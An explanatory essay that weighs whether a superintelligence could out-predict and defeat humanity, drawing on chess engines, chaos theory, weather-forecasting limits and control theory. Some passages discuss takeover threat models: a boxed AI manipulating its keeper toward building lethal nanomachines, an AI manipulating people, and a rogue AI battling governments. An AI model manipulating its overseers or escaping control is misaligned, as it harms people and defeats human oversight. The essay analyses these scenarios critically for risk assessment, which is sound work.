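# Can greater intelligence predict and outmaneuver in a chaotic, open-ended world?

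## What the dispute is about

Chess programs beat the best human players by a wide margin. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that a superintelligence would beat humanity just as reliably in a real conflict. A superintelligence here is a hypothetical AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work but still subject to physical law. Others reply that wars, markets and laboratories differ from chess because small disturbances grow into large ones, possibilities turn up that nobody had listed, and new facts come slowly, from experiments. If they are right, extra intelligence soon stops helping, and the chess record is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI could become.

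### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The best-known version of the chess argument is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* begins with the example of Stockfish, a free chess program. Even a beginner can predict that Stockfish will win, but a weaker player can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that as AIs that steer events in the real world get smarter, their particular actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

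*Vingean uncertainty*, a reference article named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, uses a thought experiment to show why this isn't a paradox, even though the result of a chess game follows from the moves. A spectator watches Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and writes down a probability for every legal move before each of its turns. A second machine, "RandomBlue", picks its moves at random using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator's forecast for each turn is the same for both machines, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An odd move from Deep Blue probably means it saw something the spectator missed, while an odd move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The forecast of the result takes into account that Deep Blue picks its moves for their effect on the result, which the move-by-move forecasts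 leave out.

Yudkowsky gave an earlier, everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of reaching the airport, because the visitor believes that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough, and knows the city well enough to do it.

The last of these is the problem. Stockfish has won a huge number of games, which shows that it knows its "city", but no superintelligence has a record of any kind in the world at large. The Stockfish argument does refute the objection that an AI could not defeat humanity unless somebody can say how. It can't establish that superior planning wins in the world as it does on a chessboard.

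### What chess has and the world lacks

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a computer science degree who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, calls chess "a poor model for the real world" in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025). Lee's own list of differences, with additions from other writers, comes to this:

| | Chess | The world |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Both players see the whole board | Generals enter battle with facts missing and facts wrong |
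| Rules | A short rulebook covers everything | Nobody has the full rulebook for a cell or an electorate |
| Moves | A closed list, about 35 in an average position | An open list that nobody can write out |
| Resets | A program can replay the game millions of times for free | A crashed car stays crashed |
| Feedback | A clear win, loss or draw within hours | Results come late, and people argue over what they mean |

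Hidden information, one of these differences, has hindered machines less than one might think. A reader replying to Lee's earlier essay, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), points to AlphaStar, a program that plays the war game StarCraft better than almost all humans even though each side sees only part of the map. But StarCraft still has the other features of chess: fixed rules, a closed (if huge) list of moves, unlimited replays and an undisputed winner. The same reader argues that the world has fixed rules too, those of physics. It does, but nobody predicts what a parliament will do from the motion of its particles, and the two sides disagree about whether any mind could.

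*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, disputes a comparison about resets by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving, but it took over two decades because mistakes on a road can kill people. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the two decades reflect how much data present-day AI needs for each lesson, not a law of nature. That seems right but incomplete, since teenagers start driving lessons with some sixteen years' experience of how people and objects move.

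It is harder to say which side the open list of moves supports. *Logical game* describes a "logical chess" in which the board is the entire universe and the rulebook is its physics. In real chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them, or rearrange the pieces while they look away. Skeptics argue that this openness prevents any planner from thinking of everything, but a defender has the same limitation. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to some mind, when that mind cannot search all the best strategies and cannot prove from the known mechanics that a given goal is out of an opponent's reach. In such a domain, openness may help whichever side searches better.

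### The skeptical argument

Together, these contrasts make up an argument against drawing conclusions about the world from chess. No single author states it exactly this way, though Lee probably comes closest.

1. Beating capable opponents in the real world takes long-range prediction.
2. The world is chaotic and open-ended, so such prediction fails beyond some horizon.
3. Thought alone cannot supply missing possibilities or missing facts. Only observation and experiment can.

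**Conclusion:** Extra intelligence therefore gives little strategic advantage.

"Chaotic" has a technical sense here. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even if the system's laws involve no randomness. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays more accurate than long-run averages.

The first premise applies well to one kind of story. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, describes an AI, shut in a box, that says something to its keeper. The remark slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories building lethal nanomachines. The AI would have to forecast every step of such a plan in advance, and chaos will make the forecast fail at some point. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries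 depend on such a story. A less fanciful plan might need much less foresight. One commenter on the same research project suggests that a capable AI would come up with plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

Lee supports the second premise with a line from Yudkowsky and Soares's own book. They write of evolution that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are", and Lee thinks the same holds for living organisms, battles, elections and cultures. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their Stockfish example already allows for unpredictable specifics. But that reply works only where someone can steer toward a result, as Stockfish does in chess and no one does in evolution.

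Lee supports the third premise partly with a historical example. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in the search for a light-bulb filament, and Lee doubts that a smarter Edison could have avoided this trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, writing in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that good predictions about the physical world often require somebody to design an experiment, run it and look at the result. The disagreement is therefore over how many experiments are needed and how slow they must be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), told Lee in an interview that a smarter designer could need less trial and error by choosing a design that tolerates uncertainty, something like Lego bricks that click into place.

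Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A player who can predict six days ahead may still beat one who can predict two, even if nobody can predict more than a week ahead. And if everyone must run experiments, a player who needs ten gets the answer before one who needs a thousand. To reach the conclusion, a skeptic has to add that humans already do about as well as anything could within those limits.

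### Prediction, control and advantage

Part of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether something can be predicted at all, whether it can be controlled, and whether one party can do either better than its rival. To see how these differ, suppose a traveler has to drive to the airport for a flight on a Friday evening three weeks from now.

Traffic is predictable in outline but not in detail. Friday evenings are slow, but a crash on the ring road at ten past five may depend on one driver glancing at a phone, and no amount of thinking could have predicted that three weeks earlier.

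A traveler can largely control when they arrive without forecasting a crash, by leaving an hour early, watching the map, and turning off when the road ahead jams. Prediction without control is also possible. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, points out that Google Maps predicts commute times but cannot clear the road. The article objects that Yudkowsky and Soares merge the two abilities by defining intelligence as prediction plus steering, when steering also takes feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares do distinguish the two in their definition, and argue that a very good predictor must also steer, if only to choose which experiments to run. This answers only part of the objection, because someone can be excellent at running experiments and have no means of moving traffic.

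When two travelers race for the last standby seat, all that matters is who gets there first. If one knows the side streets and the other doesn't, the one who knows them will usually win, even if neither foresaw a traffic jam. If there is only one road and it has one lane, being cleverer doesn't help. And if the less clever traveler lives next door to the terminal, the cleverer one will probably lose. Lee makes this last point about AI. In chess, both sides start with equal armies, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

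The skeptical argument's second premise is about prediction, but its conclusion is about advantage over a rival. The first premise has to connect the two, which it can do only if control depends on long-range forecasts.

### Headroom

How far a superintelligence could outperform humans at a task depends on the headroom, the gap between human performance and the best performance physically possible. AI Impacts explains the idea with three games.

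Most people learn as children how to force a draw in tic-tac-toe, and no opponent, however intelligent, can do better against them. Even the Stockfish argument doesn't apply here, because a player who already knows the best moves can predict a perfect opponent's moves.

Chess has a lot of headroom above the best human play. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish's Elo rating at about 3700, against a human record of 2882. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 818 points that is about 0.99, so Magnus Carlsen at his peak could expect roughly one point from a hundred games, most likely from two draws. This estimate is rough because humans and engines earn their ratings in separate pools of players. The headroom is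 at least as large as this gap, but the gap doesn't show how much remains above Stockfish. Some players in the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* suspect that the top engines could already draw against a perfect opponent. Yet Stockfish misjudges certain blocked positions in which a beginner can see that the extra pieces are useless. It still wins because such positions are rare. An AI could likewise dominate its rivals while keeping some basic blind spots.

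Pinball is the example of a low ceiling on prediction. Every bounce magnifies any error about where the ball is. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) calculates that an error the size of an atom outgrows the table's disks within a dozen bounces. So neither a human nor a machine can plan a shot through a long run of bounces. It is less clear that this limits the score. Heninger's publisher, AI Impacts, notes that a machine could react faster, or hit the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the table, and good human players already steer the ball this way.

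Low headroom can therefore mean that a task is so easy that people have mastered it, or so hard that nothing can do it well. Skeptics mostly have the hard kind in mind, but the claim that no AI can be omniscient is different from the claim that no AI can far surpass humans. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) define superintelligence more generously than usual, as arbitrarily high cognitive ability within the laws of physics, so that any limit they find also applies to weaker AIs. They argue against an idea from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and for which nothing would be uncertain. Chaos rules out such an intellect because real measurements always have some error. A commenter on their essay accepts that no AI will be omniscient but still expects ample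 headroom above humans. The commenter imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would outclass any human institution even though it could not forecast next month's weather.

Proving that a forecaster can't be omniscient doesn't prove that it can't be much better than humans. Suppose the best possible forecaster could get 70 questions out of 100 right. It would be only slightly better than people if they already score about 68, but much better if they score 30. AI Impacts makes this criticism of the work of Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who hold that intelligence counts for less over long time spans. In its view, their argument supports a smaller AI lead than expected, but not one close to zero.

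Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where they attribute the machine's lead to speed. In many other areas, they argue, irreducible error (the part of a forecast's error that no added data or intelligence could remove) is high, and people already perform close to the limit it sets. They give forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interest as examples, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either.

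*AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that humans are in no position to judge how random the world is. Its best example is the prediction of protein shapes. By the paper's figures, human accuracy had leveled off at about 40 percent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Neither speed nor randomness in the proteins explained the human plateau. The example shows that a long plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a physical limit. It does not refute the third premise of the skeptical argument, because AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

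## Chaos and how far ahead anything can be predicted

The intellect that Laplace imagined had to know the laws of nature and the exact present state of everything. In everyday life, approximate knowledge of the present is usually enough. For example, an astronomer who is slightly wrong about where Mars is tonight will be only slightly wrong about where it is next month. But in 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a system of just three equations, with no randomness, in which two starting points that differed by a tiny amount soon led to very different futures.

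Heninger and Johnson base their answer to Laplace on chaotic systems, in which a forecast from approximate measurements works only for a while. How long it works depends on how fast errors grow.

### The horizon formula

Let d be the error in the starting measurement. In a chaotic system a small error grows, on average, to d·exp(λt) after a time t. The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Let D be the error at which the forecast becomes no better than long-run averages. The error reaches D when d·exp(λt) = D, and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

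t = (1/λ) · ln(D/d)

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it little. An instrument k times more precise adds (1/λ)·ln k to the horizon. If one tenfold improvement adds three days, the next adds three more, though it is presumably harder to achieve. The same expression gives one forecaster's lead over a rival whose measurements are k times less precise.

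*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, tests this on a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then about 0.82, and never settles into a pattern. If the numbers are positions in meters, a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, spoils the forecast after 49 steps. Making the error a million times smaller extends this to 74 steps, which fits the formula with λ at about 0.55 per step. The paper takes measurement below the Planck length, roughly 10⁻³⁵ m, to be impossible. Even with an error that small, the forecast reaches only 3.14 times as far as with an error the width of an atom. For one case of three bodies pulling on each other by gravity, the same reduction in error extends the horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

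The paper concludes that exponential growth in knowledge may bring only linear growth in foresight, and that superintelligent machines may therefore be "minimally, if at all" more capable than humans. The first claim holds for systems like these, but the second assumes that people are already near the limit, with atom-scale measurements and knowledge of the rule that governs the system. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't forecast even the second step, however well they measured the first number, and the formula leaves out what a better mind would gain by working out the rule.

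The paper also reports that Stockfish was as likely to find the best move after examining about 8 million positions as after a billion. But even at 8 million positions, Stockfish plays far better than any human. The paper acknowledges that small leads can matter a great deal: a machine that predicts the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate trading, and a chess player who finds a better move only 5 percent of the time will win 60 to 70 percent of games.

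### Twelve bounces

Heninger's pinball calculation, published with AI Impacts, shows where the exponential growth comes from. It reduces the table to three round disks in a triangle, each of radius R = 2 cm, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table has no friction or slope, and the ball moves at constant speed. The player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

1. Suppose the ball's path misses the center of a disk by a distance b. The ball then strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ.
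2. A small error db in the path therefore produces an error in the angle of dθ = db/(R cos θ).
3. The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it came in, so the error in its new direction is twice as large, 2dθ.
4. The ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk, and by then the error in its path is at least 2L·dθ. Since cos θ is never more than 1, that is at least (2L/R)·db.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. In twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the center of the next disk could miss it completely. In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A measurement a thousand times finer would extend the prediction by ln 1000/ln 5 bounces, or about four.

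Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfect measurement, which would make d zero and the horizon infinite. The more precisely anyone measures the ball's position, the less definite its velocity becomes, and an error in velocity soon turns into an error in position.

Heninger puts the smallest possible uncertainty in the ball's position at about the width of an atom, which is too large for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times finer. But that improvement adds only ten bounces to the forecast, raising the limit from about 12 to about 22. The heat motion of the atoms in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner.

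Treating the ball as a quantum object doesn't help either. Its wave packet, the region where it might turn up, widens at the same exponential rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. Once the packet has spread over the whole table, quantum mechanics gives only the odds of finding the ball at each spot, and even a superintelligence can't reduce the remaining error. These limits apply to a forecast made at launch. The writer Gwern Branwen objects that a player who can keep nudging the ball doesn't need such a forecast.

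### Two weeks of weather

Governments have spent decades trying to forecast the weather further ahead, with the help of satellites and faster computers. Meteorologists often score a forecast by how well its departures from the seasonal average match the real ones, and count it as useful while the correlation stays above 0.6. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) puts the useful range of the best forecasts at about ten days on that measure, up from seven days three decades earlier. Over roughly the same period, five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks became more accurate than two-day forecasts had been in 1990.

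To find out how much further ahead weather could be forecast, Zhang and colleagues compared simulations from the main European weather model with one another. They started groups of ten simulations from slightly different states, first with differences as large as today's measurement errors and then with differences a tenth as large. Reducing the differences tenfold extended the forecast range by up to five days.

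Their example is a cold spell that hit northern Europe in January 2016. Fifteen days ahead, even the smaller errors ruined the forecast. One simulation made northern Europe slightly warmer than normal and put the extreme cold over most of the United States. At that range, the simulations resembled each other hardly more than weather picked at random from past years for the same date.

Lorenz argued in 1969 that a further tenfold improvement would not add the five days that the horizon formula predicts. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why. In the atmosphere, motions of different sizes act on each other, which Lorenz's 1963 equations don't describe. An error in the position of a large storm system doubles in about three days. An error in a single cloud doubles faster, and an error in an eddy inside the cloud doubles faster still. So a forecaster who measures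 finer detail starts with a smaller error, but that error grows faster.

In Palmer's simple version of the arithmetic, a weather model is accurate for seven days, and a bigger computer lets it represent details half the size. If errors at the new scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days, and halving the scale again adds one and three-quarters. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 14 days. Lorenz wrote that the horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect. It is stricter than the logarithmic limit, under which enough precision could still extend the forecast to any horizon.

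When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid flow behave this way, so the case rested on simplified theory and simulations. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig reduced the starting errors in a physics-based model step by step, from their present size to a thousandth of it. Down to about a tenth, each reduction by the same factor extended the horizon by the same amount of time, as the horizon formula predicts. Further reductions extended it less and less, and it leveled off at 12 to 13 days. Forecasters today are still in the first range, where better measurements extend the horizon logarithmically.

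### Can AI see further?

Since about 2022, AI models such as Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast have learned to forecast the weather from about forty years of past weather data. They predict how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next without solving the equations of physics, and they match or beat physics-based models on many measures.

Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past records alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this would take 10³⁰ years of data. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for the next step, and forty years of data were enough for them to forecast well. Treating the limits of one method as the limits of the data was a mistake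 that could also affect other claims about what no intelligence can predict.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They took GraphCast forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and gradually adjusted the starting state until the forecast fitted better. This reduced the error at ten days in every case, by 86 percent on average. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to up to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill at 33.

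Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depend on knowing what the weather later did. But the adjustments were about the size of ordinary errors in weather records, so nobody could have ruled out the better starting states. Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting states would produce useful forecasts for a month. They suspect that errors in small-scale motion affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought.

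An adjusted starting state might also work by canceling out GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 percent, against 62 percent for GraphCast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026) reports similar gains from adjusting GraphCast itself and leaving the starting states alone. A good fit therefore can't show how much of the original error came from the measurements and how much from the model.

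They then adjusted both at once, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent. The remaining changes are more likely to be real corrections to the measurements, although finding them still requires knowing the outcome.

AI models also may not reproduce chaos correctly. Selz and Craig gave six of them starting errors a thousandth of the usual size, and none reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. Some, including Pangu-Weather, behaved as if better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely. Others seemed to have a limit, but it came from numerical noise, which in two models disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues,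 2026) tested four AI models that forecast a range of outcomes. In all four, errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of the smallest errors.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both the AI models' accuracy and their missing butterfly effect to the training data. The models typically learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart, which leave out small, fast motions. They can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather patterns without learning how rapidly errors in them grow.

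Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version gives them for only 2.0 days, and small errors in it grow much as they do in a physics-based model. In a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained only on occasional snapshots of the slow variables forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on everything.

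Ignoring detail that nobody can track improves forecasting, and smarter forecasters might take this further. But it also weakens the argument from the month-long forecasts, because a model that lacks the fastest kind of error growth can follow the weather for a month from the right starting conditions, even if the real atmosphere would make any forecast fail sooner. If Vonich and Hakim are right anyway, the limit on predicting daily weather moves from two weeks to about five.

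### What outlasts the forecast

Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular day in July five years from now, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than the January before it. Heninger and Johnson accept that in relatively simple chaotic systems, the long-run statistics stay predictable after the details no longer are. For example, the values of the square-and-subtract rule stay between −2 and 2 forever, and a very rough starting measurement is enough to know this.

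AI weather models show the same difference between predicting details and reproducing statistics. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) compares eight of them on runs far longer than any useful forecast. Three produced stable and realistic weather for ten simulated years, though their extremes were somewhat too mild and too rare. But a model that forecasts well for a week can still fail in long runs. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports that several published models drift, lose the seasonal cycle or become numerically unstable.

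Forecasters can also estimate how far to trust a particular forecast. They typically run a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states, and if the results stay close together, the weather is in a predictable phase. Palmer describes how relief agencies use the resulting probabilities to act before an extreme event is certain. They choose a threshold in advance and send food, medicine and shelter once the chance of the event passes it.

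Even within one system, some parts are predictable for much longer than others. *Impact of tropical teleconnections on the long-range predictability of the atmosphere* (2023) uses a simplified model whose slow tropical part behaves like the El Niño cycle and loses predictability over years rather than days. Systems can be compared by their Lyapunov time, 1/λ, which is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

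| Chaotic system | Approximate Lyapunov time | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of neurons | Usually under a second | AI Impacts |
| Pinball among three disks | 0.6 of a bounce | AI Impacts |
| Position of a large storm system | 4 days | Palmer, from Lorenz's doubling time |
| Tropical part of a simplified climate model | 7 years | *Impact of tropical teleconnections* |
| Slow churning of the Earth's mantle | Probably over 100,000 years | AI Impacts |

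A planner who knows only that a system is chaotic therefore knows little about whether forecasts of it are reliable. Earth's mantle may well be chaotic, but no human plan runs long enough for that to matter. Earthquakes are still hard to predict, partly because rock breaks on a much shorter time scale than the mantle beneath it moves.

Sometimes even the statistics become unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways this can happen. In a non-stationary system, the long-run pattern changes unpredictably, so past averages are a poor guide to future ones. A multistable system can settle into several different patterns, depending on how it starts. If a ball is balanced on a ridge between two valleys, for example, someone may know exactly how balls roll in each valley without knowing which valley this one will end up in.

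Some regularities remain even then, such as the distribution of energy among large and small eddies in a turbulent fluid. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might find others people have missed. They also say that inherent unpredictability is much harder to prove for messy systems than for textbook ones. Extending the argument from weather to elections or wars requires separate evidence about those systems.

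### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson are especially interested in the human brain. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in the sense organs can all behave chaotically. If the Lyapunov time were one second, a brain scan a billion times more precise would extend an exact forecast of the chaotic activity by only 21 seconds.

AI Impacts concludes that chaos in the brain could limit how well a superintelligence manipulates people. Wherever a person's brain activity is chaotic, a computer copy of the brain would stop matching the original within about a second, so the AI couldn't reliably find a remark that works by testing thousands on the copy. It would have to rely on general knowledge of how people tend to react, as human manipulators do. It might be better at this than any human, but AI Impacts thinks the limit on how well such manipulation can work could be fairly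 low. An obvious check would be how well the most effective human brainwashing has worked, but AI Impacts says it has not looked into this.

The weak point is the step from neurons to behavior. Neurons don't always behave chaotically. Recordings of whole-brain activity are hard to predict, but researchers usually can't tell whether that is due to chaos or noise. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the brain magnifies atom-sized differences enough to affect a person's choices. Either way, a commuter who took the 8:10 train every day last month will probably take it tomorrow. AI Impacts accepts that much behavior is this predictable, either because the relevant brain activity isn't chaotic or because its statistics are stable.

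A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay agrees that nobody could predict one person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but thinks it would be crazy to expect that of anyone. The same commenter rejects their suggestion that chaos in the brain might make human-level AI harder to build, arguing that if a brain benefits from unpredictable activity, a program could get the same benefit from random numbers. Another commenter points out that people manipulate each other all the time without modeling anyone's neurons.

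These replies seem right about most kinds of manipulation. A swindler who writes to a million people needs to know roughly how many will answer, but not which ones. Chaos is a more serious obstacle to a plan that depends on one guard opening one door on one night, especially if the planner has to choose what to say to the guard a week in advance.

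## Controlling what cannot be forecast

A putt is an open-loop plan, in which the golfer settles everything in advance. The golfer can't touch the ball again after the stroke, so the stroke has to allow for every slope on the way to the hole. Driving is closed-loop control, in which someone repeatedly acts, observes the result and corrects. A driver turns the wheel many times a minute and needs to see only a short stretch of road.

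Closed-loop control needs much less foresight than an open-loop plan, even in a chaotic system. The skeptical argument assumes that beating capable opponents takes long-range prediction, but this assumption applies to open-loop plans.

### The objection to the pinball argument

Heninger's calculation, in which an atom-sized error grows larger than the table's disks within twelve bounces, describes a ball that is struck once and not steered afterward. Heninger concluded more broadly that if you can't predict a system, you "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well", and that chaos therefore limits how skilled anyone can be.

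Gwern Branwen calls this a non sequitur. The simplified table has no flippers and no player, so a calculation about it can't show how well anyone could play. The limit of twelve bounces doesn't matter either, since Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion from 120 or 1,200.

In real pinball, experts catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so the ball seldom enters the chaotic part of the table. Heninger describes this technique and adds in a footnote that it makes for "a pretty boring game". Branwen says, without giving a source, that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. But even one hour of steady play is far longer than twelve bounces.

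Chaos does not limit the score in pinball, because the best strategy avoids long runs of bounces among the disks.

Branwen argues more generally that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very fast can manage with crude forecasts and weak pushes. Branwen's example is a fusion reactor, where very fast but not very smart systems contain plasma that is extremely chaotic and would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

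### Fivefold growth, with and without correction

To see how much correction can do, suppose that something's distance from its target grows fivefold at every step, about as fast as errors grow in Heninger's pinball.

1. At each step, a sensor measures the distance with an error of at most e.
2. The controller applies a push that would bring the next distance to exactly zero if the measurement were perfect.
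3. The measurement is slightly wrong, and its error grows fivefold, so the next distance is at most 5e.
4. The controller measures again and cancels that distance too. Old errors never pile up.

| Steps | Error if nobody corrects after the first measurement | Error with correction at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5e | 5e |
| 3 | 125e | 5e |
| 6 | 15,625e | 5e |
| 12 | About 244 million e | 5e |

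To keep a chaotic system on course, a controller only needs a forecast that lasts until its next correction. If a device could nudge a pinball at every bounce, a camera with an error of 0.1 mm, a million times the width of an atom, would be accurate enough to keep the ball within 0.5 mm of its course indefinitely. If the device acted only at every third bounce, the ball would stray by up to 12.5 mm, still less than the 2 cm radius of the disks it bounces off. At every fourth bounce, it would stray by up to 62.5 mm and could miss a disk completely.

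### How much information feedback needs

Control theory, the study of how to steer systems, gives an exact minimum for how much information the sensor must supply. Suppose the controller knows only that the distance lies within a certain range. After one step, that range is five times as wide. If the sensor can send one of five messages, each can identify one fifth of the wider range, which brings the uncertainty back to where it was. Any new disturbance, however small, would make the uncertainty grow again, so the sensor has to supply more than log₂(5), or about 2.3, bits per step, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

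This is a case of the data-rate theorem. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that if distances grow by a factor *a* at each step, the sensor needs at least ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 different messages to choose from, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. Fivefold growth therefore requires six. If each disturbance is at most *B*, then with *M* equally spaced messages the uncertainty settles at *B*/(1 − 5/*M*) in either direction. It never settles with five messages, but it settles at 6*B* with six and 2*B* with ten.

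Rare, very large shocks can throw the system outside the range that the messages cover. The controller that Kostina and colleagues designed checks for this at regular intervals. If the system has escaped, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system, then resumes normal operation. They also showed that control is still possible when a small fraction of the messages are lost.

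The theorem also connects control with the prediction horizon, because the minimum rate in bits is the Lyapunov exponent divided by ln 2. The faster a forecast loses accuracy, the faster new observations have to arrive. Measuring a pinball's position to the width of an atom gives about 28 bits of information relative to the width of a disk. A forecaster loses 2.3 of those bits per bounce, so they run out after twelve bounces. A controller that receives three new bits per bounce can continue indefinitely, because it gains information faster than it loses it.

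When errors grow in several directions, the required rate is the sum of the rates for each direction. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that for nonlinear systems, which include all chaotic ones, the same sum applies to holding the system at a single balance point, but keeping it within a wider region is a different mathematical problem.

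No AI can get below these minimums, however intelligent it is. For a system with only a few unstable directions, they are very low compared with the millions of bits per second that even a cheap camera supplies. The theorem doesn't cover how strongly the controller has to act.

### Controlling chaos with small nudges

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke of the University of Maryland showed that chaos can make a system easier to control. A chaotic system typically has many repeating patterns that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. All of them are unstable, so the system never stays in one, but it eventually comes close to each. The method is to wait until the system is near the desired pattern and then keep it there with tiny adjustments.

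The rule "square the number, subtract 1.9, and repeat" is a simple example. One of its patterns is a single number, about −0.9663, which the rule turns into itself. If the sequence reaches −0.96 and is left alone, it moves away from that number, at first roughly doubling its distance at each step, and six steps later it is at −0.62. But if someone subtracts 1.8879 instead of 1.9 just once, the next number is −0.9663. This change of 0.6 percent at the right moment stops the chaos, and even smaller changes keep it stopped. In systems with more variables, the nudge puts the system on a path that leads into the pattern by itself.

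Some unstable systems can be controlled without measuring them. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. This setup is called Kapitza's pendulum, after the physicist Pyotr Kapitza, and Branwen calls it the stupidest possible controller. The pivot's top speed has to exceed the speed an object would gain by falling the length of the pendulum. For a 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm either way, that takes about 32 vibrations a second. The data-rate theorem still holds, because the vibration makes the upright position stable, so small errors stop growing.

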